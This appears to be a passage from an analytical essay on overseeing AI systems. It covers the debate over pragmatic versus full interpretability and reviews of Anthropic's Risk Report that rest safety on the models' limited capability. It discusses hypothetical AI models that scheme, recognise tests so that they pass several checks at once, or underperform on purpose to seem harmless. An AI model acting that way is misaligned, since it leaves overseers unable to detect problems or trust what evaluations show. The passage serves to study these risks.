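Interpretability could give overseers evidence about a model's internal workings that readable answers don't provide, but researchers disagree about how fully they should try to understand models. Nanda's team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering but now pursues what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team picks a concrete task relevant to safety, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model. It tries the simplest methods first and judges its work by whether it solves the task.

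They changed course partly because progress had disappointed them. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a network's internal numbers imperfectly, and they saw no sign that the errors would go away. They had also expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. In the Sonnet case, the direction from a single pair of prompts did at least as well. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers switch off a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and thinks no single approach will guarantee alignment.

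Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious goal. He argues that understanding a model's mechanisms helps most when its behaviour fits several hypotheses, for example when people want to know whether it is scheming. The overseer faces this problem with T and C, so Gao's argument is a strong reason to want full understanding, if anyone can get it in time. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for using them. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, even after inventing it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, also objects to judging the field by its effect on chosen metrics.

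Nanda's team replies that full reverse-engineering is one bet among several and that others may well continue with it. On present evidence, the team is right about the next few years. Gao's own sparse models are readable only in part and very expensive to train, while a crude method has already exposed a problem in a leading commercial model. Amodei is more hopeful than Nanda. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet on a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced systems by 2030–2035.

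With the pragmatic approach, developers can add a detector with little effect on what the system can do, but some risk remains. Suppose a deceptive system has a one in five chance of passing each of three different checks. If the chances are independent, its chance of passing all three is one in 125. But if it passes because it detects that it is being tested, it may pass all three for the same reason, and the chance could be close to one in five.

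### Safety that rests on limited capability

A system too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals, so an overseer can sometimes avoid the problem of T and C. External reviewers of Anthropic's models have relied heavily on this argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It separately addresses the possibility that a model misbehaves only in certain contexts, which is close to hypothesis C. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that such misalignment may be harder to find than the company expects and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

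METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

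A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered much weaker models, had also given limited capability as one of its reasons for reassurance. This is a good reason as long as models remain limited. But evaluators learn what a model can do by testing it, and a model could do badly on purpose to seem harmless. Anthropic's argument therefore starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, which people have to establish before they can rely on the models' weakness.

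The margin is also shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.
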